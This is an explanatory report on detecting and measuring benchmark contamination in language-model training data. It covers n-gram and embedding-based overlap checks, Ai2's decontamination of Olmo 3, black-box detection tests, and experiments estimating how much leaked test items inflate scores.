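Most developers check for overlap in roughly the same way, though the details differ. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents a training corpus built mainly from permissively licensed text, describes a typical check.

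1. **Normalise.** A program puts all the text into a standard form, for example in lower case, so that differences in formatting don't hide a match.
2. **Tokenise.** It splits the text into words or tokens. *MixtureVitae* also drops very common English words at this point.
3. **Index.** It stores every run of n tokens from the test items in an index. *MixtureVitae* uses runs of 13 and leaves out boilerplate such as exam instructions.
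4. **Match.** It goes through the training documents and looks up their runs in the index.
5. **Apply a threshold.** It flags an item or a document if enough of the runs match.

To show what this procedure can and can't find, the table compares an invented test item with four texts that might occur in training data. The item is "A baker sells 12 loaves on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. How many loaves does she sell in total?" It has 21 words, so it contains 14 runs of eight words, nine runs of 13 and two runs of 20.

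| Training text | 8-word runs shared (of 14) | Words in those runs (of 21) | 13-word runs shared (of 9) | 20-word runs shared (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same problem in capital letters | 14 | 21 | 9 | 2 |
| The same problem with 15 loaves instead of 12 | 10 | 17 | 5 | 0 |
| "On Monday a bakery sold a dozen loaves, and on Tuesday it sold double that number. What was the total?" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
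| "Ana bakes 30 loaves, gives away 4 and sells the rest. How many loaves does she sell in total?" | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If one shared run of eight words is enough to flag a text, the program catches the exact copy and the copy with a changed number, but it also wrongly flags the text about Ana's loaves, a different problem that ends with the same stock question. Requiring a run of 13 words avoids this false alarm, but requiring 20 misses the copy with the changed number. The program misses the paraphrase at every length, even though a model that had learned the paraphrase's answer would know the answer to the test item.

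A higher threshold would also avoid the false alarm. If at least half of an item's words had to match in runs of eight, the check would flag only the first two texts. But a rewritten version of the problem might say "A baker sells 15 loaves on Monday and three times as many on Friday" and keep the final question. This version shares one run of eight words with the test item, as Ana's problem does, so no threshold on these counts could flag only one of them.

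Some developers adapt the procedure to catch particular kinds of editing. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) masks digits before looking for exact matches, so problems that differ only in their numbers still match. This would catch the change from 12 loaves to 15, but not the Friday version.

A search that relies on 13-word runs also can't find test items with fewer than 13 words. The baker problem would have only about 12 words left after a program dropped the common ones.

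### The choice of n and the threshold

Developers have mostly chosen n and the threshold by judgement. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared the options systematically with a method they call ConTAM. They had access to the pretraining data of two model families, Llama 1 and Pythia, and tested seven models on 13 benchmarks. They tried runs of 8, 10, 13 and 20 tokens and four ways of turning matches into a score.

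Nobody could tell them which test items were truly contaminated, so they judged each rule by the models' scores:

estimated performance gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the items not flagged

A model that has memorised the flagged items should do better on them than on the rest. For each model and benchmark, Singh and colleagues chose the flagging threshold that made this gain largest relative to its statistical error.

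Runs of eight tokens worked best on almost every benchmark. In PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, 67.9% of items had at least one match in Llama 1's training data with runs of eight, compared with 33.8% with runs of ten. The additional items raised the estimated gain, so Singh and colleagues concluded that the longer runs had missed real overlap. Ignoring runs that occurred only a few times in the training data also missed real overlap.

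The best threshold varied widely between benchmarks. It was about 5% for Big Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and up to 40% for Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. By comparison, Google's report on its PaLM model counted an item as contaminated only if at least 70% of its eight-token runs occurred in the training data. Singh and colleagues suggest that such strict rules may explain why earlier reports found little effect from contamination.

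Counting only the longest match in each item, instead of adding up all the matches, gave the most consistent results. This rule showed a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other three rules. It was the only rule that showed any such gain for GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark MBPP. Word problems contain many ordinary phrases, such as "to make every square inch of the", and matches from unrelated documents can add up to a high score.

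These results depend on the assumption that a good rule flags items on which the model does better. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a rule would also look good by this standard if it happened to flag easy questions. They also found that larger models often benefited more from contamination, and the models they tested date from 2023, so the best thresholds for current models could differ.

More recent developers still check for overlap in quite different ways. *K2-Horizon* uses runs of eight tokens, as Singh and colleagues advise, but removes a document only if its match score is at least 0.85. It reports contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its data. A lower cut-off would have produced a higher rate, but the reported figures do not show how much higher.

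### How Ai2 decontaminated Olmo 3

Ai2's Olmo 3 is a good case for judging a check because outsiders can search its training data for test data that Ai2 missed. Ai2 concentrated on the mid-training and long-context stages and wrote a program for them called decon, which K2-Horizon's developers later adapted.

As *Olmo 3* explains, decon samples runs of tokens from a training document at regular intervals. When one of them matches a test item, the program searches outwards in both directions and collects further matches, until it has met 11 runs that don't match. It then calculates how much of the item it has found:

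overlap = total weight of the item's runs found in the document / total weight of all the item's runs

Rare runs have more weight than common ones, so a stock phrase adds little. The program calculates the overlap separately for the question, the answer and any passage that the question refers to, then combines them. For an item with only a question and an answer, the default formula is:

score = 0.75 × question overlap + 0.25 × answer overlap

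A passage counts for at most 15% of the score, because it often comes from a public source and may appear in the training data without the question. The program also adjusts the weights for short questions and lowers the score of short items, which are more likely to match by accident.

If K2-Horizon's developers kept the formula's default weights, an item whose answer matches in full would reach their cut-off of 0.85 only if the question overlap was at least 80% (0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 = 0.85). A copy with a few edits spread through the question could easily fall short.

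Ai2's first version of decon missed overlap with SQuAD because of an error in preparing the text. It also mishandled DROP, a benchmark of short questions about long passages. The team noticed and fixed both problems. If it hadn't, it could have reported in good faith that it had checked for overlap with SQuAD and found none.

The corrected search found a great deal of overlap, much of it from existing public datasets such as Flan, whose creators had put benchmark items into templates to make training examples. Some of the datasets contained entire validation or test sets, and the team found a complete copy of GSM8K. The team removed matches with any part of a benchmark, including its training set, and removed more than 60,000 examples for DROP alone.

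### What outsiders found in Olmo 3's training data

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and mid-training data and all the data used to turn the base model into the Instruct model. The searched text totaled about 260 gigabytes.

They found that the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of test items from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles for which Ai2 had reported a score. Ai2 has since fixed the error. The latest version of the paper, which has the title above, gives the share of copied puzzles as at least 49.5%. An earlier version, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, gave 70%. The latest version gives 70% only for puzzles on grids of 4×4 or larger, although one sentence in its appendix still gives that figure for the whole benchmark.

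N-gram matching finds exact copies easily, so either nobody had searched this dataset for ZebraLogic puzzles or something had gone wrong with the search. Ai2's careful work on the mid-training data could not have kept copies out of the data used in a later stage.

The researchers also looked for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that express the same content as a test item in different words or code. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. To find candidates, they used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They could then measure how close each test item was to each training text using cosine similarity.

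Similar texts are not necessarily duplicates, so the researchers then labeled which ones were. For each test item and each of five training datasets, they took up to 100 candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each candidate duplicated the test item, then used a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, to review the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged.

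| Benchmark | Test items | Share with a duplicate as the closest match | Share with a duplicate among the 100 closest matches per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | 257 | 90% | 100% |
| Codeforces (competition problems) | 468 | 28.4% | 75.9% |

The same search found no duplicates of MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries and similar puzzles, in the data it covered, so the method doesn't find duplicates of every benchmark.

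### How reliable the duplicate counts are

To validate Gemini 3 Flash's labels, the researchers annotated 190 pairs by hand. The model identified at least 96% of the pairs they considered the same problem. It did worse when the test item was a special case of the training example, missing 30.4% of such pairs for Codeforces and 16.5% for MBPP. In each category the researchers considered non-duplicates, it wrongly labelled at most 5.5% of pairs as duplicates.

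Spiesberger and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because the judge missed many duplicates and they searched only a small part of the pretraining data. But false alarms could make the estimates too high, since each test item had up to 500 chances to match. For Codeforces, that makes up to 234,000 pairs, and the researchers list 1,150 of them (about 0.5%) as confirmed duplicates. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% could produce that many, and the validation sample, with 23 Codeforces problems in each category, is too small to rule it out. The second review should have removed some of the false alarms, but the paper gives no error rate for it.

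The closest matches are better evidence that many of the duplicates are real. If the confirmed pairs were all false alarms, spread evenly over the candidates, at most about 2.5% of Codeforces problems would have a closest match labelled as a duplicate, but 28.4% do. The evidence is stronger still for MBPP, where the judge labelled about 40% of a random sample of candidates as duplicates, far more than its error rate could explain. The 75.9% figure for Codeforces depends much more on the accuracy of the labels.

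The figures also depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. In 63.2% of the Codeforces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of the MBPP pairs, the training example and the test item pose different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only about 27% of the Codeforces pairs and 30% of the sampled MBPP pairs restate the same problem in similar words, another language or another programming language. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that calculates the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a short function that does the same in another programming language. Any large collection of code would contain a similar function, even if nobody had copied the benchmark.

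The paper's training experiments suggest that such duplicates can raise scores, so they still matter for interpreting scores, but they are not evidence of a leak.

Standard checks would have removed few of these pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues applied the published methods of several developers, and the most effective one removed 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs. Ai2's procedure removed 5.83% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs. The methods would probably remove a larger share from unfiltered text, because Ai2 had already removed the matches it found in the mid-training data. Even so, a developer could run any of these checks, report that it had removed all the matches, and leave most of the semantic duplicates in place.

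A few developers look for semantic duplicates. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes a search for exact copies and shared runs of eight tokens, followed by an embedding search for training examples with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. A similarity score alone is not enough to identify duplicates. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, between 60% and 85% of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, and some duplicates scored much lower. Scores from different embedding models are not directly comparable, but any fixed range is likely to include some harmless texts and miss some duplicates.

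### What black-box tests assume

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of black-box test, based on guided completion, token probabilities and item order. Each depends on assumptions about how training changes a model.

In guided completion, the model is given a benchmark's name and the opening of an item, and has to finish the item. This relies on the model having memorised the item almost word for word, which usually takes repeated exposure. It also relies on the model having linked the item to the benchmark's name, which may not have happened if the model saw the question on a page that never mentioned the benchmark. An exact continuation of a long and unusual text is strong evidence of overlap, but a model can guess a short or predictable ending.

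Tests of token probabilities assume that a model gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. The difficulty is that it also gives a high probability to simple or conventional text that it has never seen. One response is to look only at the least expected tokens in a text. Another is to compare the model with a reference model that has not seen the text:

evidence of training = log probability under the tested model − log probability under the reference model

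The comparison helps only if the two models are otherwise very similar, and for a closed model such a reference is hard to find.

In an item-order test, if a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's published order than to any of 99 random orders, the likelihood of this happening by chance is 1 in 100. This assumes that a model not trained on the benchmark would favor no particular order, which may be wrong if the items have a natural sequence, such as from easy to hard. The test also detects overlap only if the model trained on many of the items together in their published order, so it would miss items that appeared one at a time on different web pages.

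### How often the assumptions fail

Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detecting overlap and identified eight assumptions behind the methods. Using earlier studies and their own experiments, they concluded that six can fail. They did not test the other two, which apply only under very specific conditions. Each of the six has at least one known failure, but six out of eight is not the rate at which the tests fail.

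Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions: that models give higher probabilities to texts they have seen, memorise them word for word, and are more certain how those texts continue. They did not run an item-order test. They typically took 1,000 texts that a model had trained on and up to 1,000 that it had not, from the same source. They then measured how often a test rated a randomly chosen seen text as more likely to be training data than a randomly chosen unseen one. A useless test would score 50% and a perfect one 100%.

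On pretraining data, the tests' average scores ranged from 49.0% to 53.3% across the highlighted datasets, little better than guessing. Results on fine-tuning data varied much more. One test scored 99.4% on a medical dataset, while other results were close to 50%. Developers use far less data for fine-tuning and may train on it several times, which could explain why these texts are sometimes easier to detect.

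The scores rose or fell sharply when the seen and unseen texts came from different subject areas. The tests were then largely measuring how predictable each subject was. A researcher could make the same mistake by comparing an old benchmark with a new one whose questions differ in style or difficulty.

### A controlled experiment from 2026

A more recent experiment avoids this problem by randomizing which documents a model trains on. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the official mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open-data model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Ai2's original model had trained on the same data without the inserted documents, so it served as an almost perfect reference.

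The main results come from 4,832 pairs of papers, Wikipedia pages and forum posts. The model had not seen these documents before the experiment and saw each at most once during it. Tests without a reference model scored between 43% and 57%, and the near-perfect reference model raised the score to 76.7%. But when the researchers set the test to wrongly flag only 1% of unseen documents, it correctly flagged 3.8% of the seen ones. A refined version flagged 8.8%.

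With a detection rate of 3.8%, a negative result has almost no value. Suppose a model has trained on 500 of 1,000 documents. The test would flag about 19 of those 500 and 5 of the other 500. The model would have trained on 481 of the 976 documents that weren't flagged, or 49%, compared with 50% of the full set.

Detection is much easier when a model has trained on the same text repeatedly. The test began to detect most papers, at the same false-alarm rate, once the model had trained on them four to eight times. This matters for popular benchmarks, whose questions may appear on many web pages.

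Researchers can also get a clearer answer by testing whether a model trained on a whole collection of documents. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this with the near-perfect reference, and 87 with a more realistic one, the public version of the model from before mid-training. Many benchmarks have more than 87 items, but researchers would also need a suitable reference model, access to token probabilities, and similar items that the model has definitely not seen. Benchmark questions are also usually much shorter than research papers, so each would probably provide less evidence.

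### What "we found no overlap" means

A statement that a check found no overlap, or that the developer removed all overlap, means something different for each method. The table assumes that the researchers ran the check correctly.

| Method | What a reader may infer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram search of all the training data | The data contains few or no close copies of items from the benchmarks searched for | Paraphrases, translations and heavily edited copies |
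| N-gram search of one training stage | The same, but only for that stage | Exact copies in any other stage |
| Embedding search with labelled matches | Semantic duplicates are probably uncommon in the data searched | Duplicates in the rest of the data, or ones that the judge missed |
| Guided completion | The model can't easily reproduce the items from the prompts used | Training on the items, especially if the model saw them only a few times |
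| Token probabilities for single items | Very little, unless the model would have seen the items many times | Training on any or all of the items |
| Item order | The model has no detectable preference for the published order | Training on the items separately or in another order |

Authors sometimes claim more than their check supports. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a method for preparing training data, reports an n-gram search of about 62 million documents for items from nine benchmarks. The researchers removed the 243 documents with matches and describe the remaining data as "contamination-free". The search supports the narrower claim that the remaining data contains few or no exact or nearly exact copies of items from those nine benchmarks.

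## How far off can unchecked scores be?

If nobody has checked a score for overlap, the error could be nothing at all or well over ten percentage points. It depends on how many test items the model saw in training and how much seeing them helped. A simple formula needs only three quantities:

- c, the share of test items that the model saw
- a, its accuracy on items it did not see
- b, its accuracy on items it saw

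reported score = (1 − c) × a + c × b = a + c(b − a)

If a model saw a share c of the test items in training, and its accuracy is b on those items and a on the rest, its score is too high by c(b − a). For example, if it saw 20% of the items and got 90% of those right, but only 60% of the rest, its reported score is 66% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%), six points above the true 60%.

If a model saw a fraction c of the test items in training and its true accuracy is a, the overlap can inflate its score by at most c(1 − a), because accuracy on the seen items can't exceed 100%. An overlap of 5% could add at most two points to a true score of 60%. The maximum inflation is larger for weaker models. Memorising 20% of a test would add 16 points to a true score of 20%, but two points to a true score of 90%.

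The formula makes two assumptions, either of which can be false. It assumes that the model would have done equally well on the seen items and the others if it had seen neither, and that training on the seen items does not change its accuracy on the rest.

### When overlap changes a ranking

Overlap reverses a ranking only when it raises some models' scores more than others'. Suppose the model in the example is compared with one that has a true score of 64% and was trained on none of the test items. The first model scores 66% and ranks higher, although its true score is four points lower. If both models had been trained on the same 20% of items and got 90% of them right, they would score 66% and 69.2%. The order would then be correct, though the gap would be slightly too small.

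Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, on the original questions from four benchmarks and again on paraphrases of the same questions. A model that had memorised the original wording should drop in the second ranking. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places.

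The method can detect a strong effect. When Xiao and Cheng added models that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned on test items, one of them fell 17 places in the GSM8K ranking. In a simulation, rankings changed noticeably only when overlap gave some models an advantage of about 16 points. Among the public models, 95% of the estimated advantages were 3.5 points or less.

This is good evidence that overlap did not distort comparisons between those models. But the method can't detect an advantage that every model shares, so the result is not evidence for Xiao and Cheng's conclusion that overlap raised all the scores equally. The method would also miss a model that had trained on paraphrases, and all the models are several generations old.

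*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found that overlap varied much more among four recent base models (models that have not yet gone through post-training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Sometimes it wrote out other questions from the same test. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any accompanying options or passage, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K.

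The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

| Base model | Reported average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) | 77.95 | 76.48 |

Marking every leaked item wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last, but that assumption is harsh because the model could have solved some of those items anyway. If the same share of each model's correct answers on leaked items came from memory alone, ERNIE would lose first place once that share passed about 35% and would come last at about 48%. The paper does not establish the actual share.

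The uncertainty can be wide, as ERNIE's results on GSM8K show. The model scored 91.2% on the whole test and 17.2% when items found to be leaked were marked wrong, which means it got about 86% of the remaining items right. That would be its true score if it had not seen those items and they were as hard as the others. But it may well have seen them too, since the researchers could count as leaked only items that the model wrote out in full.

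A model with an inflated score may still have the ability that the test is meant to measure. In late 2026, AI systems found machine-checked proofs of open problems, and leaked answers cannot explain those results because nobody had a proof to leak.

### Comparing seen and unseen items

Developers who find overlap often estimate its effect by comparing scores on the whole test with scores on the items they did not flag. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for Llama 3 of up to eight points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a text. Such estimates can be badly wrong if the flagged items are easier or harder than the rest.

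In each row of the table below, the model saw 20% of the test items in training, got 90% of those right and has a true score of 60%. The rows differ only in how difficult the seen items are.

| Seen items | Accuracy on them without exposure | Accuracy on unseen items | Reported score | Actual inflation | Inflation estimated by dropping seen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As hard as the rest | 60% | 60% | 66% | 6 points | 6 points |
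| Easier | 80% | 55% | 62% | 2 points | 7 points |
| Harder | 40% | 65% | 70% | 10 points | 5 points |

If the seen items are easier than the rest, the comparison overstates the effect of overlap, because the model would have scored well on those items anyway. If they are harder, removing them makes the test easier, so the "clean" score of 65% is five points too high.

Easier items may be more likely to leak. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests that they tend to be shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in Olmo 3's training data. To correct for this, *Excess Separability* proposes matching seen and unseen items by difficulty before comparing them. Difficulty is measured by the share of other models that answer an item correctly, counting only models that predate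 the benchmark or have training data verified as clean.

### Experiments that found large effects

Researchers can control for the difficulty of test items by training one model with the items in its training data and another without them, then comparing the scores.

Evertz and colleagues fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small model for code, to detect security flaws in software functions from three datasets, adding between 0% and 100% of the test set to the training data. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines the share of flaws found with the share of warnings that were correct. The score rose almost linearly as they leaked more, much as the formula predicts. If F1 behaved like accuracy, those gains would mean the model did 40 to 55 percentage points better on items it had seen than on items it hadn't.

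The model was fine-tuned on the leaked items for ten passes, so ordinary leaks from the web could have a much smaller effect. Evertz and colleagues present the figures as an illustration, not as an estimate for other models. They also gave seven widely used models the first half of each of 200 functions and programmers' notes from one of the three datasets, and none of the models could complete any of them. A large effect in this experiment therefore doesn't show that the same dataset has leaked into the models people use.

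Inexact copies of test items can also raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested semantic duplicates with MuSR, the benchmark of murder mysteries and similar puzzles. They split 250 items into two halves and generated four duplicates of each item in one half. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples, including the 500 duplicates (5%), and compared them with models fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples. The table gives the difference after ten passes through the data.

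| Base model | Gain on items with duplicates in the training data | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Training on half of the items also raised accuracy on the other half, which violates the formula's second assumption. Olmo's average gain across the whole benchmark was about 14 points, but comparing the two halves and applying the formula with c = 0.5 would give an estimate of 2.75 points (0.5 × (16.9 − 11.4)).

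Some of the gain on the other half could be a real improvement in reasoning. To check, Spiesberger and colleagues also tested the models on another set of mysteries, TrueDetective. Olmo's score did not change, but it was already close to random guessing, so this is weak evidence either way. Qwen3's score rose modestly. The researchers describe benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory.

There are several reasons to be careful with the size of these effects:

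- The researchers took the rate of four duplicates per item from MBPP, for which duplicates are very common, and not from MuSR, which had none in the data they searched.
- In ten passes, each model met 40 duplicates of every item in the first half.
- Olmo's gain on the other half appeared late. After five passes there was no detectable difference, and by the tenth the clean model had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%. Measured against the clean model's earlier score, the gain would be about five points instead of 11.4.

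The effect also varies between benchmarks. In a separate experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 only on copies or duplicates of half a benchmark, with worked reasoning from a stronger model.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Change on that half | Change on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | +21.9 points | +21.3 points |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 |
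| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 |
| MBPP | Exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 |

Training on semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles did not improve performance and sometimes reduced it, although Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the original puzzles. Training on duplicates of MBPP exercises also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model had probably learned something about programming in general.

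Other experiments found less effect on unseen items. *Hubble* (2025) describes pairs of models that differ only in whether researchers added test items to the pretraining data. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, adding a single copy of each item raised accuracy on those items in three benchmarks. Accuracy on the other items mostly stayed the same, but it fell on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions could not answer the originals. These results may differ from those of Spiesberger and colleagues because that team added its duplicates during fine-tuning, as a much larger share of the data.

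In *CleanScore* (2026), leaking an item raised accuracy on its exact wording by 25 points compared with uncontaminated items, and also raised accuracy on paraphrases. Comparing original questions with paraphrases, as Xiao and Cheng did, could therefore miss part of the effect.

### Effects that are small or fade away

Removing overlap does not always lower scores. In 2024, the team that built DCLM-baseline, the filtered collection of web text, searched it for pages that contained a question from MMLU or HellaSwag and at least one of its answer options. They deleted the matching text and trained a new model with seven billion parameters. It scored 52.7 on MMLU and 78.4 on HellaSwag, compared with 51.8 and 77.9 for a model trained on the original data.

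Differences this small could easily be chance variation between training runs. The copies the team found probably did not raise either score by much. The search would have missed paraphrases, though, and it covered only pretraining data.

Copies of test questions in pretraining data may have little effect because models forget them. Bordt and colleagues trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data, some four times and others up to 144 times. They kept 10,000 similar questions out of the data for comparison.

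Models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as Chinchilla-optimal, scored much higher on test questions that were in their training data. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52% on questions that were not in the data, 68% on those that appeared four times and 82% on those that appeared 12 times. For a model half that size, 10,000 questions inserted once would make up only about 0.003% of the training data.

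The effects shrank as the models trained on more text. For a model with 124 million parameters, including a question 12 times in the training data raised scores by 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio. At 15 times the ratio, the researchers could no longer detect a difference. In another run, they inserted all the copies early and then kept training on new text. After training on five times the Chinchilla amount of new text, the model had no advantage even on questions that had appeared 144 times.

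Many real models train for this long. Llama 3 70B used more than ten times the Chinchilla amount of training data, and OLMo-7B used 17.5 times. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B and trained it four times on each of four benchmarks, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. About two points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA.

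Forgetting depends on what text the model trains on next and when the questions appeared in training. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, part of the advantage from having trained on the questions remained. Models also forgot the least when copies of the questions were spread throughout training. Copies of a popular benchmark question might be spread this way in a web crawl, so the experiments that placed copies early in training may make forgetting look more complete than it usually is.

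Some of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The contribution of an early update shrinks along with them:

share remaining = product of (1 − learning rate × weight decay) over all later steps

Using this formula, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These figures are rough because they could not repeat the experiment on models of that size. The formula also suggests that text from the last stages of training influences the finished model most, so overlap in those stages is more worrying.

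A model that seems to have forgotten test items may still benefit from them later. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test items in the first two billion tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After both groups went through post-training without test items, a gap of roughly two to four points appeared in nearly every comparison.

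Only part of the gap was inflation. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct answers, the contaminated models also did somewhat better on related tests they had not seen. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, they did better only on the leaked tests. Kocyigit and Yildirim did not repeat the training runs, so some of the gap could be due to chance. Even so, a developer who measured the effect of overlap only at the end of pretraining could miss some of it.

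### Tests that require a written solution

Most of these experiments used multiple-choice tests, where weak memorization of the right option can be enough to answer correctly. Many current benchmarks require the model to write out a solution, which may take hundreds of tokens. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of test using MATH, a set of competition math problems. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test.

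With up to ten copies of the test in their training data, models scored close to models trained without it. With around 100 copies, they scored nearly the maximum. Even one copy made models much better at predicting the text of the reference solutions, so a model can retain traces of a test without scoring noticeably higher on it.

The models had memorised the solutions without learning how to solve the problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they list, so rewriting a test is a very effective way to check such models.

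The gains were also fragile in other ways:

- More training on new text weakened them, as it did for Bordt and colleagues.
- Adding randomness to the choice of each token made the models lose their place in a memorised solution. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls this, from 0 to 1 cut some heavily contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40.
- Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. In the largest model, with 316 copies, the same change in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of about 400.

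These results may not carry over to much larger models. Without contamination, models of this size could solve almost none of the problems, so they could gain only by reproducing a whole memorized solution. A capable model might need to have memorized only the key step or the final answer and could work out the rest. It might then benefit from far fewer copies and be much less sensitive to temperature.

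### Correcting a score by planting known items

A developer that suspects overlap can try to estimate what the score would have been without it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting some test items in the training data at known rates and keeping others out. After training, the developer compares the model's token probabilities for the two groups to learn how to convert a token probability into an estimate of whether the model saw an item.

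The best method overall also uses a second model to estimate how difficult each item is. For each test item, let y be 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. Let m be the estimated probability that the item was in the training data, and q the estimated probability that the model would have answered correctly without having seen it in training.

corrected score = average of [m × q + (1 − m) × y] over all items

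The formula uses the model's actual answer for items that were almost certainly not in the training data, and the estimate for items that almost certainly were.

Wei and colleagues tested this on a pair of Hubble models with eight billion parameters. They used the clean model's score as the true score and simulated tests of 500 questions, 30% of which the other model had been trained on. The table gives the typical error on MMLU in percentage points. The middle column is for a simpler method, which gives less weight to questions the model was probably trained on.

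| Items in the training data | No correction | Less weight on items probably seen | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random items, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random items, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy items, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium items, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard items, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

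With 30% overlap and no correction, scores were off by anywhere from half a point to 29 points, so the share of leaked items alone is a poor guide to the error. The model would have answered nearly all the easy items correctly anyway, so leaking them barely changed the score. For hard items, exposure turned almost every wrong answer into a right one. The combined method worked very well for random and medium items, but it made the score much less accurate for easy items and left a 15-point error for hard ones.

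Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the estimate of whether the model had seen an item, and planted passages from Wikipedia often worked about as well as items from the benchmark itself. The estimate of difficulty needed several hundred items. Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies, so the method may not work for paraphrases. Only developers can use it, since outsiders can't plant anything in a model's training data.

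### From low checking rates to unreliable results

These experiments show how large the error can be when training and test data overlap, but not how many published scores are affected by overlap. The share of papers that check for overlap doesn't show this either.

Suppose that 30% of the papers in a field screened for overlap and that all of them were really free of it. If u is the share of the other papers that are affected, then:

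share of all papers affected = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × u

Nobody has looked at the other papers, so u could be anything from 0 to 1, and the share of affected papers anything from 0 to 70%.

Papers that did not check for overlap may have more of it than papers that did, because researchers who check may also choose their test items more carefully. But there is no good reason to assume that every unchecked paper is affected, since a study that used private hospital records, for instance, may have had no overlap.

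Most of the surveys count papers that acknowledge possible overlap rather than papers that check for it, which is even less informative. If 30% of papers mentioned that overlap was possible and none checked for it, anywhere from 0 to 100% of all the papers could be affected.

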